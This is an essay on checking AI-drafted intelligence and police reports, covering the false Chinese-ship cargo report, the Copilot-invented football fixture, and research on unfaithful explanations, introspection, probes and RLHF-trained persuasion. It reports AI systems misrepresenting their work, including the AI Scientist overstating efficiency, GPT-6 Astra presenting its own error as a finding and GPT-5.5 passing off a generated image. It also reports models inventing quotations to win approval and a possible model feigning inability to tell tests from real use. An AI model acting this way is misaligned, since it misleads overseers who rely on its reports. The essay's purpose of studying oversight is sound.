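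But between about 5 and 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted the opposite. Explanations removed only 6 percent of the errors on moral dilemmas, compared with 43 percent on diabetes cases. Medical cases with a short list of symptoms are much tidier than most intelligence questions, so the higher figure is a poor guide to what a supervisor could expect.

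People may get less from explanations than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to changed questions. When they saw its explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a gain of 14 correct predictions in 700 that could well be chance. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

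Participants did best when the explanation gave a rule that applied directly to the new question, and worse when it gave a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. GPT-4 is an old model and the study was small, but a supervisor who feels reassured by an AI's explanation should remember that these participants were easily reassured too.

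### Whether models can examine themselves

An AI's explanation can be useful even if it doesn't draw on self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and the substitutes worked nearly as well. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9 percent of the errors, and those from other models removed 31.7 percent. In each of the five families tested, the models' own explanations had an advantage of between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. So most of what a reader gains from an AI's explanation could come from any capable model that knew the question and the answer.

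Researchers on introspection study whether models have privileged access, meaning information about their own internal states that an outsider with the same text would lack. The evidence is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behavior did so better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. In another experiment, models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

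*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test, called concept injection. Researchers find the pattern of internal values that corresponds to an idea, such as writing in capital letters, and add it to the model's calculations during an unrelated conversation. They then ask the model about its internal state. The paper reports that models can sometimes answer accurately.

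Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this shows introspection. They found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal values from changes to their input text, so a model may only be detecting that something is odd. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that the ability does not depend on which idea the researchers inject. If so, a model might detect an influence without being able to identify it, and a supervisor needs to know what the influence was.

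Training can improve a model's predictions about itself. *Would this change your answer?* trained models on questions such as whether renaming part of a computer program would have changed their description of it. The researchers found the right answers by testing each change. The trained models became much better at predicting the effects of changes they had not seen, but only about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that read the same conversation. In another test, two models each learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself, so the improvement probably did not come from privileged access.

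A model with a reason to mislead would pose a harder problem. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that tests can expose a model that falsely claims it can distinguish two situations, but not one that falsely claims it can't. For example, a model could falsely claim that it can't tell a test from real work, then behave the same way in every test.

### Questions worth asking

The most useful questions to ask an AI are ones whose answers the supervisor can check. Suppose the supervisor asks how sure the AI is about the port official. The AI answers that it weighed his direct access and accurate record against his motive to exaggerate, and judged moderate confidence appropriate. This answer reads well, but everything in it was already in the draft, so a different model could have written it from the draft alone.

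The supervisor then asks which of the thirteen reports give a date for the move, and what date each one gives. The AI answers that only two do, both from the port official, who gave March in the earlier report and only "after the ice clears" in the later one. The supervisor opens the two reports and confirms this. The deadline in the forecast therefore depends on a single remark by the official, who was vaguer the next time. The AI could answer from the documents alone, without insight into its own workings, and the supervisor's check would have exposed a false answer.

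A supervisor can ask an AI hundreds of such questions in an afternoon, far more than any analyst would put up with. But a long conversation can make the model more likely to defend what it has already written. It is better to ask an important question of a fresh copy of the model, starting from the original draft.

Fresh copies also make it possible to test how the questioning affected the forecast. If the forecast drops from "likely" to "unlikely" after the supervisor objects, somebody can replay the conversation from just before the objection and ask for the forecast again without it, which is impossible with an analyst. A single replay proves little because the model's answers vary, so Huang and Zhang relied on many.

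Replay can also test the AI's answer to "What would change your conclusion?" by making the change and running the model again. *Would this change your answer?* did this with Gemma 3, an open model from Google that had misread a short program. In the program, randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one run of 30, which showed that the names had misled the model. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about one or two dollars.

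Replay requires the same model and the same input, including the retrieved documents and any reasoning trace. An agency that wants to question an AI about a report a year later therefore has to save all of these when the model writes the report, and make sure it can still run that version of the model. O'Neil and colleagues advise treating an updated model as a new source. The new version will readily answer questions about the old version's forecast, even though it did not make that forecast.

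## When a human analyst answers for AI-written analysis

An AI cannot remember its work or lose its reputation if it bluffs, so the obvious remedy is to have a person answer for what it writes. The AI drafts the submarine report, an analyst signs it, and the supervisor questions the analyst as before.

### What vouching requires

An analyst who vouches for a report promises its readers to stand behind its judgments and answer questions about them. Readers learn something about the report from that promise only if the analyst knew enough to refuse to vouch for it if its judgments were poorly supported.

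At a minimum, the analyst has to have opened the sources, since an AI's endnotes may cite real sources that don't support its claims. They also have to be able to rebuild the argument without looking at the draft. Given the port official's reports, the harbor pilot's remark and the satellite images, they should arrive at something close to "probably" and be able to say what evidence would lower that estimate. They also have to know what the AI contributed. An analyst who doesn't know that a program picked out the intercepted messages can't warn anyone that it may have missed one.

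If the analyst meets all these conditions, the judgment has become their own, and it matters much less whether the model's reasoning trace was faithful, because nobody is relying on it. This is a strong argument for vouching, and agencies have long worked this way with human drafts. A senior analyst who takes over a colleague's draft, reads the sources and agrees with the forecast can defend it honestly.

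Even an analyst who does all this will tend to interpret the evidence in light of the forecast if they read the forecast first. Research on accountability suggests that people who have already taken a position mostly look for ways to defend it. Analysts could write down their own estimate before they open the AI's draft, though that would use up some of the time the draft was meant to save.

A larger problem is that a rule holding an analyst responsible for a draft can't make them familiar with it. In two recent cases, people vouched for AI output that was false.

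### A Chinese ship's cargo

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing people familiar with it.

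An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and produced a conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product.

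The military planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board it, and aircraft were already in the air. According to CNN's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked harder at the report and discovered "only just before the planned operation" that AI had helped to generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

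CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) reports that it was also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or built by the government. The public accounts don't show whether the chatbot misread a real document or made up a detail, or whether anyone reviewed the report before it went out. The whole story comes from four anonymous sources, and the Defense Department told Ornedo that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports.

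Whatever check should have come between the chatbot's answer and the release of the report failed. Nobody outside knows whether the analyst opened the manifest. If they did, they either misread it too or did not compare it with the chatbot's answer. People who were about to act on the report caught the error when they rechecked the underlying intelligence, but they may have looked so closely only because they were about to board a Chinese ship. A false claim about who owned the ship might still be in the files.

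The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer unchanged, readers would have seen that it came from a chatbot. In a standard report, they would assume that an analyst had done the usual work. So the analyst in effect vouched for the finding, intentionally or not. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) describes the analyst, not the chatbot, as having misidentified the material, which is fair because the analyst had vouched for the finding.

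### A football match that never took place

The other case involves police intelligence, and the documents are public, so it is possible to see who vouched for what.

Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the city's safety advisory group, which advises on the licensing of large events, recommended that Maccabi's fans get no tickets, the option West Midlands Police preferred. The recommendation drew heavy criticism, and the group's chair asked the police for a written report of the information behind it. The police supplied one for a meeting on 24 October, where the group planned to reconsider the question.

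Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed that report in a letter to the Home Secretary on 14 January 2026. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, quotes the report's claim that Maccabi's latest UK match, on 9 November 2023, "was against West Ham United in the UEFA Europa Conference League group stage". There was no such match. One police interviewee told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

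The police did not mention the invented match in their briefing on 16 October, but Cooke thought that the errors in the later report would already have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend. The match was only one of those errors. Several others concerned disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024:

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
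|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave the figure as 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports mention one assault on one driver |
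| Several officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

These look like the ordinary exaggerations of people who have made up their minds, and Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the police assessment. But AI may have played a larger part than the inspectors knew in January. *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) reports that the Home Affairs Committee, the parliamentary committee that oversees policing, said in February that it had seen confidential evidence about the origin of some of the key claims. According to LBC, the committee found that some of the claims repeated to officials and MPs came from a Copilot query.

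The force had a dedicated intelligence structure that should have validated the material. Cooke found that some of the material never went through it, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in preparing the report. The commander who wrote the report had approval from the most senior level of the force, but neither the commander nor the approver caught a claim that anyone could have checked against a list of past fixtures.

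Craig Guildford, the chief constable, then told the inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, and repeated this to the committee on 6 January 2026. He and an assistant chief constable blamed the match on a Google search. Radio Royal reports that he wrote to the committee later that month to correct this, naming Copilot and offering his "profound apology". He has since resigned, according to The Independent's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban may have been politically influenced, say MPs*.

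In the transcript of the hearing, the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), a member asked Guildford whether he still stood by the disputed claims about Amsterdam. Guildford said he did, and that he did not doubt the integrity of the chief inspector who had spoken to the Dutch police. He added: "It was said on the basis of the information that was given to us." Nobody had taken minutes of the conversation with the Dutch police. The chief inspector had made notes and emailed a version of them to his superiors eight days later, and Cooke found that he had then disposed of the originals.

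A chief constable can't check every line his officers write, and trusting a competent subordinate is normal. But an assurance based on that trust is only as reliable as what the subordinate knew and passed on, and the committee could easily have thought it was more reliable than that.

Guildford may also have assumed that his officers weren't using AI because they weren't supposed to. In a Commons debate on 26 February, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), a committee member said that the force had been considering AI at the time but had not yet authorized it. The JC reports that an ethics panel had questioned a few weeks earlier whether the force should use AI at all. But an officer who uses an unauthorized tool has a reason to keep quiet about it, so the lack of authorization was weak evidence that nobody was using AI. If an agency bans AI but can't detect its use, the people who sign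 its reports may know less about what the AI contributed than if the agency had allowed it and recorded how people used it.

Questioning from outside the force worked in this case. The group's chair asked for a written report, which put spoken claims into a form that others could check. *The Sunday Times* took some of these claims to the Dutch police and reported on 23 November that the Dutch did not recognize them. The committee questioned the police twice. The inspectors interviewed 20 people, one of whom contradicted the chief constable. But the article, the hearings and the inspection all came after the fans had missed the match.

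### What US rules ask of the person who signs

ODNI's Directive 505 makes US intelligence personnel accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and it also includes provisions that would help an analyst vouch for that analysis properly. Personnel must understand the appropriate uses of each AI system they work with and be able to review, challenge, reject or replace its findings. Agencies must keep data traceable from an AI's inputs to its outputs as far as practicable. Where relevant, they must also design their systems so that analysts can still meet the standards for analysis and sourcing.

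The agencies must also audit their AI systems, test them for unexpected changes in performance, and have a process for deciding who is accountable when an output is wrong.

An analyst may reject an AI's finding and, if the agency complies with the directive, can trace it. The directive does not require anyone to open the sources before signing. Under these rules, an analyst who approves a draft without reading it is fully accountable for it, but that accountability helps readers only if fear of blame makes the analyst read the next draft.

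The directive probably would not have helped with the Chinese ship. It applies to agencies in the US intelligence community, and the report came from a military command, so the directive may not have covered the analyst. If it did, the report seems to have lacked the required notice to recipients that AI was involved, because officials discovered the use of AI only when they investigated.

The directive may also have lost part of its basis. Its rules on managing risk build on National Security Memorandum 25, a presidential policy on AI from October 2024. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have criticized the administration for revoking it. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) covers their letter, which calls for inspectors general to investigate the ship incident and a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting system reportedly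 relied on outdated geographic data. IANS also quotes the senators as writing that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard has kept human errors out of intelligence products, so a more realistic aim is to give whoever signs a report a fair chance to find its errors.

The agencies plan to produce many more AI drafts. In May 2024 Microsoft had just begun to offer OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks, and the product still needed accreditation, according to Fortune (2024). Since then the CIA's deputy director has predicted AI "co-workers" for its analysts, and the agency has created a report with no human involvement. Nobody can vouch for such a report until someone has read its sources.

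The Defense Department is moving at least as fast. A memo announcing its January 2026 strategy promised three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models at every level of classification, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. In May the department announced agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to run their technology on classified networks. The department aims, among other things, to "streamline data synthesis" and support troops' decisions, as quoted in the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).

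Plans for reviewing all this output are much vaguer. Under the department's principles, systems should be traceable and people should use appropriate judgment. But Schuler reports that CNN found organizations using different tools and procedures, with no single standard for verifying what an AI generates. Ornedo quotes one of CNN's sources complaining that there is "no real guidance" on how having a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties.

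### What practitioners want disclosed

People who work in intelligence have proposed ways to make an analyst's signature mean more. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that analysts, who already have to describe their sources and methods, should also describe the data an AI received, keep its prompts traceable and explain why they chose that model. It also recommends building these requirements into the AI tools. This is sensible because a tool can log prompts automatically, whereas an analyst close to a deadline may forget.

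Other proposals from inside the profession go further. Reports would show which parts came from the AI and which from the analyst. Agencies would keep audit logs and, when an AI-derived judgment turned out wrong, review how it got through. They would also train analysts to expect invented facts and overconfidence, use several models instead of one, and keep formal roles for dissenters and devil's advocates.

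In the case of the ship, marking the AI's contribution would probably have helped most. A sentence such as "A chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest; no analyst has confirmed this" would have led somebody to read the manifest before the aircraft took off. Showing the prompt would have been less useful to most readers, since a reasonable question can get a false answer.

Disclosure would have been harder in Birmingham, because the person who used the tool has to admit it. An automatic log would have helped, but only if the officer had used a system that the force controlled. The chief constable could then at least have checked the log before answering Parliament.

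Asking several models would probably catch an invented fixture, since they are unlikely to invent the same one. It would be less useful for a forecast, because models trained on similar text may favor the same outcome.

Formal dissent depends on people who know the evidence well enough to disagree. Junior analysts gain much of that knowledge by writing drafts and getting many questions back on them. If an AI writes the drafts, an agency may find in ten years that few of the people who sign its reports could have written them. The Cipher Brief's piece warns more generally that tradecraft can turn into a performance. One example would be analysts filling in a disclosure form without looking at the sources.

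### How carefully people check

All these proposals assume that the analyst will check, but psychological studies of pilots and others who work with usually reliable automated aids give good reason to doubt that they always will. People tend to follow such aids even when other available information contradicts them, and to miss problems that the aids don't flag. This tendency, called automation bias, affects experts as well as novices. Lapses in monitoring are most common when people have other work competing for their attention, and practice alone does not eliminate them.

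A cockpit alarm is very different from a written forecast, and there is much less evidence about how intelligence analysts check AI drafts. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, ordinary readers were poor at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but they could not open any sources, which an analyst usually can.

Better AI may make the problem worse. If one draft in 50 contains a serious error and an analyst handles five drafts a week, serious errors will be ten weeks apart on average. Each clean draft in between will make checking seem more like a waste of time, and the analyst will be under pressure to check less.

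The effect on an office could be large. Suppose an office used to check 100 AI drafts a month carefully and caught 90 percent of the serious errors. With two such errors per 100 drafts, it let one through about every five months. If the same staff now have to approve 300 drafts a month and catch only half of the serious errors, three get through every month, 15 times as many as before, even though the drafts are no worse.

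Accountability helps somewhat. In flight-simulation experiments, people who knew they would have to answer for their accuracy showed less automation bias, which supports having an analyst vouch for AI-written work. But accountability works through fear of being caught, so it should work best where someone else is likely to check, and many intelligence judgments never face a clear test.

### When checking costs less than writing

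Defenders of AI drafting can reply that imperfect checking is enough if the report is at least as good as one the analyst would have written alone and takes less time to produce. Human authors make mistakes too, as most of the errors in the Birmingham table may show.

The reply is convincing for stated facts. If a report has 40 endnotes and each takes five minutes to open and compare, the analyst needs three hours and 20 minutes, while writing the report from scratch might take two days. The invented football match would have taken a minute to check, and the ship's cargo might not have taken much longer for someone who could read the manifest. Apparently nobody checked carefully in either case until late, so the cases show that people can skip a quick check when a great deal depends on it, not that careful checking fails.

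AI saves less time when the analyst has to check what a draft leaves out. In the earlier example, a program searched 4,000 intercepted messages and passed on 60. The analyst can easily read the 60, but reading the other 3,940 at one minute each would take about 66 hours, far longer than writing the report. No agency will spend that long on every report, so in practice the analyst can vouch for the evidence in the report but not for the program's selection of messages.

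It would be more honest to put that limit in the report than to let a signature cover everything. An analyst might write:

> An AI model drafted this report and proposed the forecast. I have read the thirteen reports it cites and would give the forecast the same likelihood. I have also read the 60 intercepted messages that a search program selected from 4,000, but not the rest. The program misses about one relevant message in five.

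An official who reads this knows that a person has weighed the cited evidence and would defend the forecast. They also know that an order to the squadron could be among the 3,940 messages that only the program has searched, and can decide whether to have someone read them.

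## Checks that do not depend on the AI's own account

An analyst who signs an AI draft can read all thirteen reports it cites and still not know which ones the forecast depended on. If the analyst asks the AI, it will generate a plausible answer that may be wrong. The agency can find out more reliably by experiment.

### Taking a source away

The most direct way to test whether a source mattered is to remove it and run the analysis again. This addresses the condition that a cited source was in fact used, which no endnote can establish. The test has four steps:

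1. Run the same model on the same documents many times, because its answers vary, and count how often it judges the move "likely".
2. Remove everything that came from the source, including summaries and later reports that repeat it.
3. Run the model the same number of times on what remains.
4. Compare the two counts.

Suppose an agency does this for the port official. All the numbers in this table are invented.

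| Draft | "Likely" with the official's reports | "Likely" without them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 runs | 44 of 50 runs |
| B | 45 of 50 runs | 12 of 50 runs |

Both drafts could have the same endnotes and account of the official's access and motives. Removing him cuts draft B's rate of "likely" forecasts from 90 to 24 percent. By the formula that Bürger and colleagues used for medical diagnoses, at least (0.90 − 0.24) / 0.90, or 73 percent, of those forecasts depended on him. If he turns out to be lying, readers should stop relying on draft B's forecast. His lies would change little about draft A's forecast, and readers should ask what it does depend on.

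Fifty runs can't rule out a modest influence. The difference for draft A is 2 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The agency would need about 200 runs with the official's reports and 200 without to have a four in five chance of detecting a drop from 90 to 80 percent.

The agency should also run the model with no reports. If the output is still "likely" in 40 of 50 runs, the forecast came mostly from the model's training or from the request. The agency could then remove the deputy director's remark from the request and run the model again.

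When documents overlap, the test can miss a source that matters. If the agency removes the official's eleven reports one at a time, the other ten may keep the forecast at "likely" each time. The same test on Curveball's 100 reports would have suggested that none of them mattered. So the agency has to remove reports by origin, which requires good source descriptions. Two separate sources can also hide each other's influence if either alone is enough to produce the forecast. Testing every combination of thirteen reports would take 8,192 versions of the file, or about 410,000 runs at 50 each, so somebody has to choose which groups to test.

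Removing a source also makes the input shorter and may leave references to a missing report, so it is useful to compare the result with that of removing an irrelevant report of about the same length. A deep research agent may also search again and find a substitute. The agency can keep the other documents fixed to learn how much the draft depended on the source, or let the agent search to learn what the whole system would have concluded without it.

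The test shows that a model depended on a source, but not whether the source was reliable. Draft B's result could come from a model that relied on a fabricator or from one that relied on an excellent source.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

Rerunning an analysis requires a record of what went into it, and many AI agents log their searches, the documents they retrieve and the programs they run. In a February 2026 proposal, *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues argue that such logs are not enough, because they record what a system did but not which evidence supports which claim.

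One example is The AI Scientist, a system that plans experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. Its task was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network. The method it tried was more accurate but needed 23 percent more computation and took 18 percent longer. Its paper nevertheless presented this as improved training efficiency. The logs recorded what had run, but independent evaluators still spent hours working out how the system had arrived at the claim.

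Rasheed and colleagues propose that an agent should store its sources, reasoning steps and claims as a network of links. Each link has a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and the supporting links also have a strength from 0 to 1. Reviewers could then measure four things:

- **Provenance coverage:** the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to a source.
- **Provenance soundness:** the share of citations in which the source supports the claim.
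- **Contradiction transparency:** the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports.
- **Audit effort:** the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

Suppose the submarine report makes 20 claims. If a reader can trace 18 of them, coverage is 0.90. If 24 of its 30 citations support their claims, soundness is 0.80. If the sources conflict on four points and the report mentions only one, contradiction transparency is 0.25. A supervisor who saw that low score could suspect that the report had left out something like the cut in the navy's fuel budget. Checking each endnote would not reveal the omission, because no endnote cites the source on the fuel budget.

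These links help a reader confirm that a source exists and supports a claim, but they are weaker evidence of how the AI reached its judgment. If the model generates the reasoning steps in the network, those steps can be rationalizations, just as a reasoning trace can. Contradiction transparency also requires someone to find all the conflicts first. Rasheed and colleagues illustrated their measures with one constructed example of four sources and three claims, in which explicit links raised the first three measures to 1.0. They have not shown that reviewers with such links catch more errors.

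### Finding where a citation went wrong

Many deep research systems divide the work among several AI agents. Searchers extract or summarize web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Information can change at each step. Similarly, a warning that the information came from a single source had disappeared from the estimate on Iraq by October 2002.

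In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (August 2026) showed how to use logs to find which agent caused an unsupported sentence in the final report. They compared each such sentence with what the last agent had received. If that agent had added something unsupported or lost a citation, they attributed the error to it. Otherwise they repeated the comparison for the agent before it. They applied this method to three leading open-source systems on 20 research questions.

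In reports by Nvidia's AI-Q, the cited sources supported 58.7 percent of the claims that needed a citation. The figure was 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit. AI-Q's orchestrator introduced 84.7 percent of the errors in that system. About 31 percent of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, meaning sentences that the agent's own inputs did not support. Most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations for statements that the inputs did support. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, and its errors were mostly hallucinations. It often invented a statistic and attributed it to a source. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a test of overall quality.

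AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in 31 percent of its sampled sentences, compared with 71 percent for the researcher. The orchestrator still accounted for most of the final errors, partly because it writes the final text. The method also works backward and stops at the first fault it finds, so an orchestrator error can hide an earlier one by the researcher.

The most reliable material in AI-Q was text extracted from a single page, which had errors 3.8 percent of the time. Summaries of several pages had errors in 62 percent of sentences. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving the orchestrator extracts instead of the researcher's notes. In a separate test, they told it not to use uncited information. On a larger set of questions, each change raised the share of supported claims from 64.5 percent to nearly 70. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the gains may be partly due to chance.

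A language model labeled all of these errors, and its labels matched people's on 76 percent of the 50 sentences that both labeled. That is good enough to find which part of a system fails most often, but a supervisor who wants to know where a particular claim went wrong should read the log.

Logs can also help show whether a program chose the 60 intercepted messages well, which the signed report on the submarines left open. A reader cannot tell this from the selected messages alone. With the log, a reviewer could read a random sample of 200 of the 3,940 rejected messages in a little over three hours. If none is relevant, it is unlikely that more than about 1.5 percent of all the rejected messages are. That could still be nearly 60 messages, so the sample would reveal a badly flawed search but could easily miss one important order.

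### Having someone else do the work

An agency can also give a second analyst the question and the original documents, but not the draft. If the analyst and the draft both reach "likely", the evidence probably supports that forecast, however the AI arrived at it. This addresses the condition that the reasons bear on the judgment, and it gives the agency someone who can answer questions from memory. It also takes about as much work as writing the report without AI. The agency could do it for its most important reports and a random sample of the others, which would show how often its AI drafts go wrong.

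A second review is worth less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of serious errors. If their mistakes are independent, 4 percent of serious errors get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 12 percent do, and if they always miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing.

Using another AI as the reviewer is much cheaper, but the reviewer has to start early enough. Rasheed and colleagues point out that AI reviewers often receive the same evidence as the AI that wrote the draft. These reviewers can check whether the draft is consistent with that evidence, but not whether the first AI searched badly or answered the wrong question.

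The research group Epoch AI, for example, tested AI models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who saw only the results could easily have accepted this, but someone who set up the experiment again would probably have chosen a different limit and obtained different results.

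AI reviewers may also favor their own work, a tendency called self-preference. If an agency asks a model to choose between its own draft and an analyst's, the model may choose its own even when the analyst's is better. This risk is realistic because current models still fall short of good human work on some tasks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

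Researchers disagree about how much of this apparent self-preference is favoritism. A model may approve its own wrong answer to a mathematics problem because it can't solve the problem, and it might approve the same answer from anyone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates the two explanations by comparing how a model judges its own answers with how it judges those of models with similar ability. On one set of mathematics problems, this comparison reduced the apparent self-preference of Qwen2.5-72B from 54.1 to 20.0 percent, and 5 of the 11 models tested no longer showed any. On a set of multiple-choice questions covering many subjects, however, 7 of the 11 still showed a statistically significant preference for their own answers.

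A model that approves its own errors is a poor reviewer, whether it favors its own work or can't recognize the errors, but the cause affects which replacement an agency needs. Any other model would help if the cause is favoritism, but if it is inability, the agency needs a reviewer that is better at the subject.

A more capable version of the same model may not help. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and could make it worse.

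Two models can also have different standards even when neither strongly favors its own work. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges only slightly favored stories from their own character or model family. Intelligence reports are very different from stories, but an agency that used several AI reviewers would still have to find out whether they disagreed about the evidence or only about what makes a good report.

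An AI's work can also look better than it is. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety compares the work of AI models and people on tasks that include designing a bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the finished room, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. The center built an automated judge that opens such files and inspects them as a client would, but concluded that human judges are still necessary. A reviewer who reads only an AI's summary of its evidence could be misled in the same way.

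The best approach is probably to use a model from a different company, give it the original documents, and first test it on drafts in which the agency has planted errors. If it finds 15 of 20 planted errors, its approval of a new draft is some evidence that the draft is sound. Disagreements between the models are also useful because a human reviewer can start with them.

### Reading a model's internal states

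All these checks examine only the model's inputs and outputs. In principle, researchers could look inside the model to see which influences produced a judgment. This would provide a faithful explanation without asking the model for one.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic came close to this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation too hard for it, along with an answer the user claimed to have found. The model wrote out steps that looked like a real calculation. The researchers traced how its internal values affected one another and found that it had worked backward from the user's answer, choosing an intermediate number that would lead to it. The tracing revealed the kind of hidden influence that the hint experiment tests for, and also showed how it had entered the written steps.

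The equivalent for an agency would be discovering that a model had started from the deputy director's expectation and interpreted the reports to fit it. Current methods are far from doing this routinely. Lindsey and colleagues' method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were much shorter than thirteen intelligence reports.

A probe, which takes less computation, is a simple program that learns to recognize a pattern in a model's internal values. Researchers collect the values from cases they have labeled, such as honest and deceptive answers, and train the probe to tell them apart. It can then monitor new answers with almost no extra computation. But a probe detects only the kinds of behavior in its examples, and nobody has a labeled collection of forecasts in which a model secretly deferred to a deputy director.

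Agencies might also use a second model to interpret the first one's internal values. Garg cites 2025 research in which models explained their own internal values better than other models did, even more capable ones. If that holds generally, the best interpreter may be a model closely related to the one that wrote the draft, and it may miss the same things.

Reading internal states also requires access to them. Anyone can examine an open-weight model, but the developer of a commercial model would have to give the agency access or do the work itself. If the developer did the work, the agency would be relying on the developer's account.

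### Judgments that no reviewer can follow

Suppose an AI bases a forecast on 10,000 intercepted messages and combines them in a way that no analyst can reconstruct. Removing sources could show which groups of messages mattered, and a second model might reach the same forecast, but neither check would show whether the evidence justified the forecast. The reviewer would have to judge the explanation by how convincing it seemed, and training may teach models to be convincing.

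Developers often train models with human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second one rates highly. If the raters can't tell that a persuasive answer is wrong, training rewards it as much as a correct one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes models more misleading. In one task, a small model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes per question to decide whether the model was right. They could read the story, but it was usually too long to read carefully in that time. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a computer program was correct, and they could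 run it.

After the model was trained, people approved its answers about the stories 6 to 9 percentage points more often, depending on the version of the training, and its programs 14 points more often. But the answers and programs were hardly more likely to be correct. In one version, people accepted 65.1 percent of the wrong answers about the stories, up from 41.0 percent before training. The trained model sometimes invented quotations or selected only favorable evidence. Its programs passed the simple tests that people tended to try but failed harder ones.

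Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had worked almost perfectly (a discrimination of 0.993) on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model. A probe trained on planted deception may therefore miss a model that has learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

Later work casts doubt on the main result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model that predicted ratings was never given the stories. The model being trained was given only the beginnings, and 86 to 88 percent of those did not contain enough information to determine the answer. Since it could hardly learn to answer correctly under these conditions, it is unsurprising that it learned to give convincing answers.

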